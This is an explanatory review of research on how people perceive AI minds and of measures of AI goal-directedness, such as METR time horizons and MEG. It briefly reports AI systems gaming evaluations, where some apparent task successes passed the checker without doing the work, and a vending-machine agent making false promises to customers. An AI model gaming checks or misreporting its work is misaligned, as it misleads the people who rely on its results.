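*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* tested reactions to an imaginary assistant called Corion. The autonomous version could turn itself on, and it abandoned its calculations to read about wind and heat. The sentient version had moods and took intense pleasure in a cool breeze. The first experiment varied only autonomy, the second only sentience, and the last two both.

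The table compares the first two experiments with the fourth, the largest, which had 1,451 people. The effects are in standard deviations, and those for the fourth experiment are converted from its published test statistics.

| Reaction | Autonomy, varied alone | Sentience, varied alone | Autonomy, both varied | Sentience, both varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corion has a mind | 1.47 | 2.14 | 0.71 | 1.96 |
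| AIs deserve good treatment | 0.44 | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| AIs may be harmful | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.11 | Not significant |
| Advanced AI should be banned | Not significant | 0.30 | Not significant | Not significant |

Across all outcomes and experiments, the average effect was 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. But the descriptions changed opinions of Corion's mind far more than they changed opinions about how to treat AIs.

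A single score for mind would be most misleading for predicting threat. In the fourth experiment, only autonomy reliably raised perceived harm, even though sentience raised perceived mind nearly three times as much as autonomy did. A single scale would have predicted that the sentient Corion would seem more threatening. The third experiment, with 741 people, also found that only autonomy reliably raised perceived harm. The effect was small, particularly in the fourth experiment, but the harm questions were about robots and AIs in general, and one story about an assistant can probably change such opinions only a little.

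Unease and threat therefore seem to depend on different perceived capacities. People felt uneasy about the supercomputer that could feel, but barely so about the one that could plan. An autonomous assistant made AI seem more dangerous, while a sentient one usually did not. Giving a machine fewer signs of emotion might make it less creepy without making anyone feel safer.

Agency and experience differ less clearly in how they relate to moral concern. Autonomy and sentience both increased concern, by similar amounts in the fourth experiment. Concern was lowest when Corion had neither capacity, and having both did not reliably increase it beyond having one. Perhaps any clear sign of a mind is enough to make people think an AI deserves some consideration. But when Ladak and colleagues asked about particular AI systems, experience predicted how wrong people thought it would be to harm them better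 than agency did.

### Having a mind and being a companion

People may also use the word "mind" mostly for one dimension. *It feels, therefore it is* (Koban and Banks, 2023) reanalysed six studies in which 967 people watched or met Ray, a humanoid robot that a hidden person controlled. The participants rated Ray on Malle's three dimensions and then said whether it had a mind, and about half said it did.

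Koban and Banks calculated how the odds of a yes changed with each extra point on a seven-point scale, with the other two ratings held constant:

| Rated capacity | Odds of saying that Ray has a mind, per extra point |
|---|---|
| Affect, such as feeling happy | × 1.76 |
| Reality interaction, such as moving on its own | × 1.40 |
| Social and moral capacities, such as telling right from wrong | × 1.08 (not significant) |

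For someone equally likely to say that Ray has a mind or that it doesn't, rating Ray one point higher on affect would raise the chance that they say it does from 50% to 64%, and rating it one point higher on reality interaction would raise that chance to 58%. Affect best predicted whether people said Ray had a mind, even though it was the capacity they doubted most, with average ratings well below those for reality interaction in every study.

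Malle's own studies grouped planning and setting goals with social and moral capacities, so the weak result for those capacities suggests that a person could consider a robot a capable planner and still see no reason to say that it has a mind. Answers to a yes-or-no question about minds are therefore more closely related to ratings of experience than to ratings of agency. Koban and Banks caution that the answers might have influenced the ratings. People gave both after seeing Ray, and someone who had already decided that it had a mind might have raised their affect ratings to match.

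The two ratings may also go with different kinds of companionship. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* asked 46 people, recruited at places such as fairs and a museum, what mental capacities they thought AI had. They then talked for 15 minutes with Jackie, a chatbot made with the Replika app, and rated its potential as a companion. People who had ascribed more agency to AI were more likely to think Jackie could inspire or improve them, while those who had ascribed more experience were more likely to think they could feel connected to it and in step with it.

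Each link accounted for only 11% or 12% of the variance after controlling for the other kind of companionship. The two kinds were also hard to tell apart, with a correlation of 0.78. Describing Jackie beforehand as having a mind raised ratings of connection but had no clear effect on ratings of self-improvement. That fits the same division, but the sample was small and the evidence that people had absorbed the description was weak. A larger study could easily find that people simply like some companions more than others.

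### When one rating raises the other

Researchers often call agency and experience independent, as Gray and Wegner did in 2012. Part of that independence comes from varimax rotation, which keeps the two dimensions uncorrelated however closely people link the capacities. In the companion study, where the researchers averaged the items for each dimension instead, agency and experience ratings of AI correlated at 0.48.

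One reason for this overlap, according to the experiments with Corion, is that people infer one capacity from the other. A description that covered only sentience raised perceived autonomy by about 37 points out of 100, and one that covered only autonomy raised perceived sentience by about 30. The inference was weaker when the description specified both capacities, but in the fourth experiment sentience still raised perceived autonomy by 0.42 standard deviations, and autonomy raised perceived sentience by 0.24.

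The difference between the two directions may be even larger than these figures suggest. The autonomous Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, which implies that it could sense the temperature. Because the researchers counted sensing as part of sentience, this description may itself have suggested some sentience. People may infer autonomy from feeling because the two concepts overlap. In a pilot study, 100 people ranked the capacities that make up sentience and autonomy, and free will featured in both. People who imagine a being with feelings may also imagine it wanting things and acting on those wants, but a machine can run itself without having feelings.

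Despite this overlap, a single score isn't enough, because two ratings can rise together across people or machines and still have opposite relations to a third thing, as intelligence and experience did with taking ChatGPT's advice. But the overlap means researchers can't assume they have changed only one dimension. In the second Corion experiment, describing the AI as sentient made it seem more threatening. That effect vanished once people also read whether Corion was autonomous, probably because many readers of the earlier description had assumed that a machine with feelings would also act on its own. This is less of a problem for the supercomputer experiment, where perceived agency was 1.83 for both the computer described as having feelings and the ordinary one.

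## How goal-directed capability in AI systems is measured

People who rate an AI system highly for planning and working towards goals could be responding to how difficult a task it can complete, how fully it uses its abilities for a given goal, or how well they can predict it by assuming that it has a goal. These can differ. For example, a gifted student may skim an exam paper while a weaker one uses their ability more fully by checking every answer. A student who always ticks the shortest answer is easy to predict, but assuming that they want to pass doesn't help predict their answers.

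AI researchers have developed a separate measure for each of the three. Ratings of agency could track one measure and not the others, so anyone who claims that these ratings follow what a system can do has to specify the measure.

### How long a task a system can complete

METR, a research non-profit, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to finish it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to finish the kind of task that an AI system succeeds at in half of its attempts.

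To calculate it, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. The AI system then attempts every task about six times, and in most cases a program checks whether it succeeded. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

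ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable system, and a higher β means its chances fall faster as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the odds are even and their logarithm is 0, so the 50% time horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites figures that METR gave for the best public models of early 2026, a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. With t in hours, a curve through those two points has an α of 1.66 and a β of 0.46, and it predicts the following:

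| Human time for the task | Chance that the AI system succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 3 hours | 72% |
| 6 hours | 61% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 39% |

Each doubling of the task's length cuts the odds of success by 37%. This decline is gradual, so the 80% horizon is only an eighth of the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is more relevant to someone who needs dependable work.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the system works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Succeeding "half the time" is an average across tasks, and the success rate on individual tasks near the horizon can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes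 and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The latest values

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster after 2024. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

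METR's older set of tasks had by then become too easy for the best models. In May 2026 it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it published results from a new set with much longer tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give a much earlier value, for GPT-4, which shows how far the models have come:

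| Model | 50% time horizon | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| o3 | About 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | Faisal |

METR has changed its tasks and methods over this period, so small differences between rows mean little. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the tasks were long enough to test it properly.

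### What a time horizon leaves out

The growth rate of time horizons is better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

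The difficulty of a task for AI systems doesn't rise evenly with the time it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This limits a newer method, *BRIDGE* (2026), which uses AI systems' results to predict how long people would need for tasks that nobody has timed. If two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI systems, the method can't distinguish between them.

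The kind of task is a more serious limitation. METR's original tasks were self-contained, mostly about software, and easy for a program to check. Time horizons in other fields can be far longer or shorter. The November set added work that requires judgement, and the models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

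Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is just as wide in ordinary research work. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which converts scores on a different index into horizons. But the direction of Naam's result is believable, because METR also found that performance drops substantially when people judge work as a whole instead of using an automatic check.

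Even the ranking of the best systems depends on the field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compares scores on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but on software Fable leads by 167 to 164. A rater thinking of math and one thinking of software could therefore disagree about which system is more capable, and each would be right about the field they had in mind.

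A horizon also measures what a system did, which may be less than it could have done. METR first tests different tools and settings to try to get the best performance from each model, but a failed run looks the same whether the system lacked the ability or stopped too early. Apparent successes can also be misleading, and according to Metavert, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of those on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. A system that passes the checker without doing the work may be very capably pursuing a goal other than the one the user intended.

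### How fully a system uses its abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from its use. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their method is to test a model on the parts of a task, estimate how well it would do on the whole if it used those abilities fully, and compare the estimate with what it actually does:

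goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A model that acts at random scores 0, and one that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if it does the task badly. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated what the model can do.

All the tasks involve a small set of simulated blocks, which the model handles by writing commands such as "pick up a":

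| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the highest two-block tower | Estimating the height of a block |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and Execute | Build those two towers | The same, and building a specified arrangement |
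| Combined | Build them without knowing the heights in advance | All of the above |

The measurements are noisy, with a typical error of about 10%, but the model can repeat them any number of times. In Plan and Execute, each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and the reply has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. This is the closest any of these tests comes to measuring self-control, the other half of many agency scales.

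One of the published runs of Cognitive Effort had three blocks, of 9.35, 7.91 and 6.39 cm. They can be divided into two towers in three ways, and the lower tower is always the single block. Choosing at random gives an average lower tower of 7.88 cm. Suppose the separate tests show that a model can always find the best division, which gives 9.35 cm. In ten attempts at the whole task, it chooses the best division six times and the second best four times, for an average of 8.77 cm. Its goal-directedness is (8.77 − 7.88) / (9.35 − 7.88), or about 0.61. A weaker model, whose separate tests predict no more than 8.77 cm, would score 1 for the same towers.

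Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks. Several models used their abilities fully on Cognitive Effort, but none clearly did so on Information Gathering or the Combined task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.

The models usually failed by measuring too little. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but took none. Four measurements per block would have halved the typical error. The same model was more careful in an Information Gathering run, where it measured the two most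 promising blocks four times each and built the highest possible tower.

Models with high ability did not always make full use of it. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but they did no better than the other models at Plan and Execute, which lowered their scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made mistakes on Plan and Execute, but they scored very high because they did about as well as their results on the separate tasks predicted.

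To test whether the drop came from the length of the conversation, which can make a language model less accurate, the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts of a task one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they tackled the whole task themselves, so length was not the main cause. Encouragement helped only a little. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved when told to "really go for it", but its results stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

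The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and mostly kept that order on a test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. This suggests the score reflects a stable property of a model, at least on tasks with blocks. It is unknown whether the same would be true for writing a report or repairing a program.

The method depends on a model making a full effort in the separate tests. A model that was careless in both those tests and the full task would get a high score, because its abilities would be underestimated. The score covers only the goal in the instructions. If developers trained a model to keep its answers short, it might take few measurements because of that competing goal rather than a lack of direction. The researchers left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies, so the results provide little evidence about today's agents.

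### How well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure of goal-directedness based on Dennett's intentional stance, which holds that assuming a thing has a goal is justified when it helps to predict what the thing does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is based on how much that assumption improves predictions.

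The calculation starts with a candidate goal and asks what a system with that goal would do. Such a system might be brilliant or clumsy, so there is a separate prediction for every level of success. Each prediction assumes that the system reaches that level but otherwise behaves as randomly as possible, which is the meaning of "maximum entropy". This avoids building in any assumptions beyond the goal. MEG takes the prediction that fits the system's behaviour best and measures how much better it does than guessing at random:

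MEG = max over q of E[ ln q(d | s) − ln(1/n) ], added up over all decisions

Here d is the action the system takes in situation s, n is the number of actions available, and q(d | s) is the probability a goal-based prediction gives to that action. E is the average over what the system actually does.

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction then gives an 80% chance to the cheese and 20% to the other side. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's move is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. Other mice would score as follows:

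| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The last row is intentional, because a mouse that always avoids the cheese is as easy to predict from the cheese's position as one that always finds it, and is unlikely to be avoiding it by accident.

A thermostat that always turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm also scores 0.69 per decision, the maximum for a choice between two actions. It is as goal-directed as the perfect mouse, but it can't do anything else and would fail every task in METR's collection, so MEG doesn't measure how impressive a system is. The score adds up over decisions, so a thermostat that makes 100 of them could reach 69. Scores from different settings can therefore be compared only after dividing each by its maximum.

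MEG doesn't show why a system falls short. The mouse with a score of 0.19 may have a poor sense of smell or little interest in cheese. Everitt and colleagues criticise earlier measures, including MEG, for ignoring such differences in capability.

An agent's MEG also depends on how difficult its goal is. MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent that had to cross a small, windy grid without falling off a cliff. Its MEG fell towards zero as they made more of its moves random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the agent still moved as well as possible, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. When they instead searched for the goal that best explained the agent's moves, the score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the target.

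The researcher's choice of goal can also make the score meaningless. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly predictable if its "goal" is to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think researchers would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. A sensible measurement would need a goal outside the text, such as producing a program that works, and a setting where researchers can test other ways the system could behave. This is hard to arrange for large systems, and MacDermott and colleagues ran their own tests only in small simulated worlds.

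*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to overcome the limits of observing behaviour. It first tests an agent's capabilities, because an agent that repeatedly fails may lack skill rather than goal-directedness, and then changes the agent's surroundings. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The researchers also tested whether they could read information about the goal from the model's internal activity. This would be evidence that the model represents the goal, although it might not act on it.

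### The same systems in different orders

Three hypothetical AI systems show how far the measures can diverge. Each has a time horizon from a set of software tasks. Each also repeats a simple task many times, deciding which of two machine parts is faulty, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| System | Time horizon | Correct with full use of abilities | Actually correct | Use of abilities | MEG per decision |
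|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong but careless | 40 hours | 99% | 80% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Average and fairly careful | 1 hour | 95% | 90% | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Weak but thorough | 4 minutes | 70% | 70% | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The careless system has the longest horizon, the weak one makes the fullest use of its abilities, and the average one is the easiest to predict by assuming that it wants to find the fault. Someone who watched all three might well rate the average system highest for working towards a goal, since it finds the most faults. Someone who had only read their results on long software tasks would probably choose the careless one.

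Of these measures, only the time horizon is available for many real systems across several years. Everitt and colleagues tested only eight models, in early 2025, and none is among the most capable today. MacDermott and colleagues did not apply MEG to language models.

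## Whether perceived agency tracks goal-directed capability

No study seems to have both collected agency ratings for a set of AI systems and measured how well those systems pursue goals. The evidence on whether the ratings track that ability is therefore indirect. It includes experiments that change a robot's manner but not its abilities, and tests of how well people predict a language model's answers.

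On the capability view, people's ratings of a system's agency rise, at least roughly, with what it can achieve. On the presentation view, people respond mainly to how the system looks and talks and to what they have been told about it. Interpretivists, who follow Dennett, question what there is for the ratings to track. They hold that whether a system has goals depends only on how well we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does.

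### The case for capability

The agency ratings that Ladak and colleagues collected for 14 AI systems look sensible. The game-playing program Cicero scored highest, ahead of ChatGPT and the Roomba vacuum cleaner. AlphaZero, another game-playing program, also scored above ChatGPT. Few raters could have known any test results for these systems, yet they gave high ratings to two that are very good at planning ahead.

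Perceived agency should also track capability to some extent because people predict what machines will do by attributing goals to them, and they would probably stop if the predictions kept failing. Shevlin (2026) argues in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that people can often predict ChatGPT's response to a prompt by treating it as a helpful and honest assistant with beliefs and goals. For example, someone who asks it for a nut-free cake recipe can expect the recipe to leave out almonds, without knowing how the program works. Shevlin did not test this claim.

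A machine's appearance can also indicate what it can do. *Toward RAPS* (2024), which introduces a scale for how autonomous a robot seems, gives the example that someone who notices a camera on a robot can reasonably assume the robot may be able to see an object in front of it. But the paper warns that such expectations often overestimate or underestimate what a robot can do.

Perceived agency could roughly track capability even if people miss small differences. They might be unable to tell a program with a two-hour time horizon from one with a four-hour horizon and still rate both above a vacuum cleaner in agency. A fair test should therefore include systems that differ widely in capability.

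### The case for presentation

Supporters of the presentation view can attribute the same ranking to the short descriptions that raters had just read. If the descriptions were accurate, the ratings could track capability through them. But an equally impressive description of a program much worse than Cicero would probably have produced ratings just as high.

A robot's manner can change how people see its mind even when its planning ability stays the same. Wallkötter and colleagues programmed two versions of NAO, a small humanoid robot, to play the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between three poles. Both versions always found the shortest solution with the same search program. The social version waved, nodded, looked at its partner and talked about what "we" should do, while the other looked only at the game and announced whether moves were optimal. About 60 people each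 watched videos of one version and rated its mind on a five-point scale. The ratings averaged 2.39 for the social robot and 1.79 for the other (d = 0.82, where d is the difference in standard deviations). In a separate experiment, 77 people saw a picture of NAO with one of two descriptions written to convey the same facts. The description that suggested more mind raised ratings by a similar amount (d = 0.76).

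These results support the presentation view, but they don't show how much perceived agency changed. Wallkötter and colleagues averaged all the capacities from the 2007 survey into one score, so much of the increase could have come from items about feelings. The video experiment also lost 170 of its 232 participants to failed attention checks.

When 99 students played the game with the robot in person, neither its description nor its manner had a significant effect. The capability view would predict this if people rely less on presentation once they can judge a robot's behaviour for themselves. However, the average rating was 0.19 points higher with the more flattering description, and higher by the same amount with the social manner. Each difference is about 0.24 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.6. The online and in-person effects did not differ significantly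 either (p = 0.069 and 0.107). So presentation may matter less in person, but the experiment was too small to establish that.

Good manners can also raise ratings. Frazier, McCurry and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived Agency Changes Performance and Moral Trust in Robots*, showed 122 people videos of a wheeled robot that either followed a social norm or broke it. It joined the end of a queue or cut in, or it entered an elevator at a polite distance from another passenger or crowded them. The average ratings, from 1 to 7, were:

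| Question about the robot | Followed the norm | Broke the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Did it act intentionally? | 6.14 | 5.41 |
| Was it aware of what it was doing? | 5.83 | 4.88 |
| Did it want to do it? | 5.41 | 5.03 (not significantly different) |

A robot that cuts a queue reaches the front sooner. If its goal was to be served, the rude robot pursued that goal more effectively, and raters still saw it as less intentional. But they may have thought it failed to notice the queue, in which case they were judging its competence after all. The larger difference in perceived awareness fits this explanation. Frazier and colleagues also cite an experiment with the opposite result, in which people saw more of a mind in a robot that cheated at rock-paper-scissors.

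For chatbots, the most important part of presentation may be conversation. Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, proposes that people treat fluent, responsive conversation as a sign of agency because, for almost all of human history, only living beings produced it. On this hypothesis, the response depends on how many of these signs a system gives, and it persists even in people who know the system has no mind. Macrine presents no new data, and the hypothesis is hard to separate from the capability view because more capable language models usually converse better. The hypothesis also concerns people's reactions during a conversation, which may differ from their survey answers. Chen and colleagues' companion video raised ratings of language models although the models had not changed, so what people have heard about the models affects their survey answers.

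### Interpretivists and realists

Both views assume that there is some fact about a system that the ratings could match. For interpretivists, that fact is about predicting the system's behaviour. Shevlin summarises their position as the view that having beliefs and desires means being a system whose behaviour people can fruitfully explain by ascribing them. Dennett argued that goals are still more than a convenience, because ascribing them works by picking out "real patterns" in behaviour that someone who ignored goals would miss.

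Under interpretivism, the ratings can still be wrong. If assuming that a program wants to win predicts its moves very well, people who deny that it has that aim are wrong, even if they are in the majority. An interpretivist should therefore compare the ratings with something like maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) rather than with a time horizon. MEG measures how much assuming a goal improves predictions.

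Shevlin illustrates the appeal of this view with imaginary aliens who have cities and art but nothing like human emotions, hunger or pain. People could describe the aliens without those concepts, but could hardly make sense of their behaviour without some notion of what they believe and want. If that is enough to credit the aliens with beliefs and desires, an interpretivist can ask why it should not be enough for software.

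Realists reply that a system could behave as if it had goals without having any, because having goals depends on what happens inside it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, the best-known realist, held that a belief or desire involves an inner representation that helps cause behaviour. He also held that a thinker must be able to recombine the parts of its thoughts into new thoughts.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) split the question into whether language models have inner representations of the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. Their best example of representation is Othello-GPT, a language model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers never gave the model a board or the rules, but it learned to produce legal moves. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to predict the state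 of the board from the model's internal activity, and it got only 1.7% of squares wrong.

A probe might find information that the model never uses. To rule this out, the researchers edited the model's internal activity to represent a different board, and the model's moves changed to suit the edited position. Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation, because a model trained on games from three of the four possible opening moves did equally well on games from the fourth.

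Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for dispositions to act inconclusive. A language model may respond very differently to two similar versions of a prompt, which makes it hard to say that it is pursuing one goal. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the responses. The second reply is easy to abuse because almost any answer could please someone, so it would need to predict which answers the model will not give.

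The evidence on behaviour is now old and comes mostly from GPT-3 and GPT-4. Today's agents work through far longer tasks, which gives researchers much more behaviour to examine. But completing a long task once doesn't show that an agent would pursue the same goal if the prompt were reworded.

The answer also depends on which theory of belief is right. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that if beliefs and desires are dispositions to behave and reason in certain ways, then agents built on language models can have them. Psychofunctionalists, who define mental states by the roles they play in human psychology, may disagree because such agents work so differently from humans internally.

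Shevlin sorts the possible attitudes to AI systems into three frameworks:

| Framework | Do language models have mental states? | Is it appropriate to talk as if they do? |
|---|---|---|
| Mindless machines | No | No |
| Mere roleplayers | No | Yes, as with characters in a novel |
| Minimal cognitive agents | Perhaps some, such as beliefs and desires | Yes, for those states |

A common argument for the mindless machines framework is that a language model only predicts the next word. Shevlin objects that explanations of the same system at different levels can all be correct. For example, neurons explain how a person senses temperature, but it can still be true that the person feels cold and wants a coat.

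The roleplay framework explains some strange behaviour well. A version of Claude that Anthropic put in charge of a vending machine told customers it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Treating this as a character's line makes more sense than taking it literally. But an actor playing an angry character intends to seem angry, and Shevlin asks what fills the actor's role if the model has no intentions. One answer is that the model combines patterns from human writing. Shevlin finds this more convincing for early models, which drifted between voices, than for current assistants, which keep a consistent character while they search the web and take in new information.

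Shevlin therefore leans towards the minimal cognitive agents view, and suggests that belief may come in degrees along several dimensions. The argument relies on a distinction between "shallow" concepts, such as belief and desire, which describe what a system tends to do, and "deep" ones, such as pain, which also depend on how its body or brain works. If ordinary raters make a similar distinction, that would help explain why they rate machines higher on agency than on experience.

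This dispute is mostly separate from whether perceived agency tracks goal-directed capability. Agency ratings could rise and fall with what AI systems achieve even if every system were a mindless machine. If some systems really had goals, people could still judge those goals mainly by whether the system had a friendly voice.

### What the scales ask about

Agency ratings can't closely track goal-directed capability if the survey items measure something else. The 2007 agency factor included self-control, memory and morality as well as planning. A language model's time horizon could double without giving anyone reason to think it had become better at telling right from wrong.

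Averaging the agency items can hide a change in perceived planning. Suppose people rate a new model 35 points higher than its predecessor for planning, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the same on the other items. An average of all seven agency items from 2007 would rise by only 5 points, while an average of planning and self-control, the two items that Ladak and colleagues used, would rise by 17.5.

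Trafton and colleagues developed a scale specifically for perceived agency. HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Agency (PA) Scale* (2024) lists its 13 items and an attention check. The items fall into roughly three groups:

| Subject | Items |
|---|---|
| Purposes and wants | Acts with purpose; has goals; can create new goals; wanted to perform these actions |
| Range of abilities | Adapts when the situation changes; would cope in new surroundings; handles many kinds of work; would do well as an actor in a play; would do well at hosting a dinner party |
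| Social behaviour | Can communicate; can show emotions; treats others as if they had a mind; changes its behaviour according to how people treat it |

The items on abilities could be compared with performance. Much like METR's tasks, hosting the dinner party is a goal with several steps, including planning a menu, cooking and looking after the guests. A language model might plan an excellent menu but could not cook it, so a low rating would be accurate even for a model with a very long time horizon on software.

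Trafton and colleagues, however, say that people perceive agency when a thing's actions seem to come mainly from its own thoughts and feelings, and less from its surroundings. Under this definition, which the scale uses, an AI agent that does exactly what its user asks could reasonably score low, even if it can do difficult tasks.

Banks's scale of perceived *moral* agency is even further from measuring ability. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)* (2024), it measures what people attribute to a machine "independent of whether it actually has agency or morality". One of its two dimensions is how much a machine seems to depend on its programming or on human control.

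Researchers have validated these scales, but not necessarily by comparing the scores with what machines can do. The database gives the scale by Trafton and colleagues full marks on a checklist that includes reliability, the choice of items and tests of validity. A scale could meet all those standards without its scores matching any machine's performance, just as a reliable questionnaire about fear of flying doesn't measure how safe planes are.

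### The same ratings, three correlations

Even with a suitable scale, whether ratings rise with capability may depend on the measure. The invented figures below are for five AI agents, with each agent's rank in brackets. "Use of abilities" is the goal-directedness score of Everitt and colleagues, and the MEG scores come from a task with two options at each decision.

| Agent | Agency rating (0 to 100) | Time horizon | Use of abilities | MEG per decision |
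|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 (1) | 20 hours (1) | 0.55 (5) | 0.35 (3) |
| B | 55 (2) | 8 hours (3) | 0.70 (3) | 0.50 (1) |
| C | 48 (3) | 12 hours (2) | 0.62 (4) | 0.12 (5) |
| D | 40 (4) | 1 hour (5) | 0.95 (1) | 0.20 (4) |
| E | 31 (5) | 2 hours (4) | 0.88 (2) | 0.41 (2) |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. If no two systems are tied, the formula is:

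ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of systems. With five systems, this simplifies to 1 minus the sum divided by 20. The ranks for agency and time horizon differ by 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the squares add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. The other two columns work the same way:

| Capability measure | Differences in rank, A to E | Sum of squares | ρ with agency rating |
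|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Use of abilities | 4, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 36 | −0.8 |
| MEG per decision | 2, 1, 2, 0, 3 | 18 | 0.1 |

Researchers using the same ratings would reach different conclusions depending on how they measured goal-directed capability. One who used time horizons would conclude that people judge agency well, one who measured how fully the agents use their abilities would conclude that people judge it backwards, and one who used a third measure would find almost no relation.

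Five systems are also too few for a firm conclusion. Eight of the 120 possible rankings would give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce one that high about once in 15 attempts. A study would need about 30 systems to have a good chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

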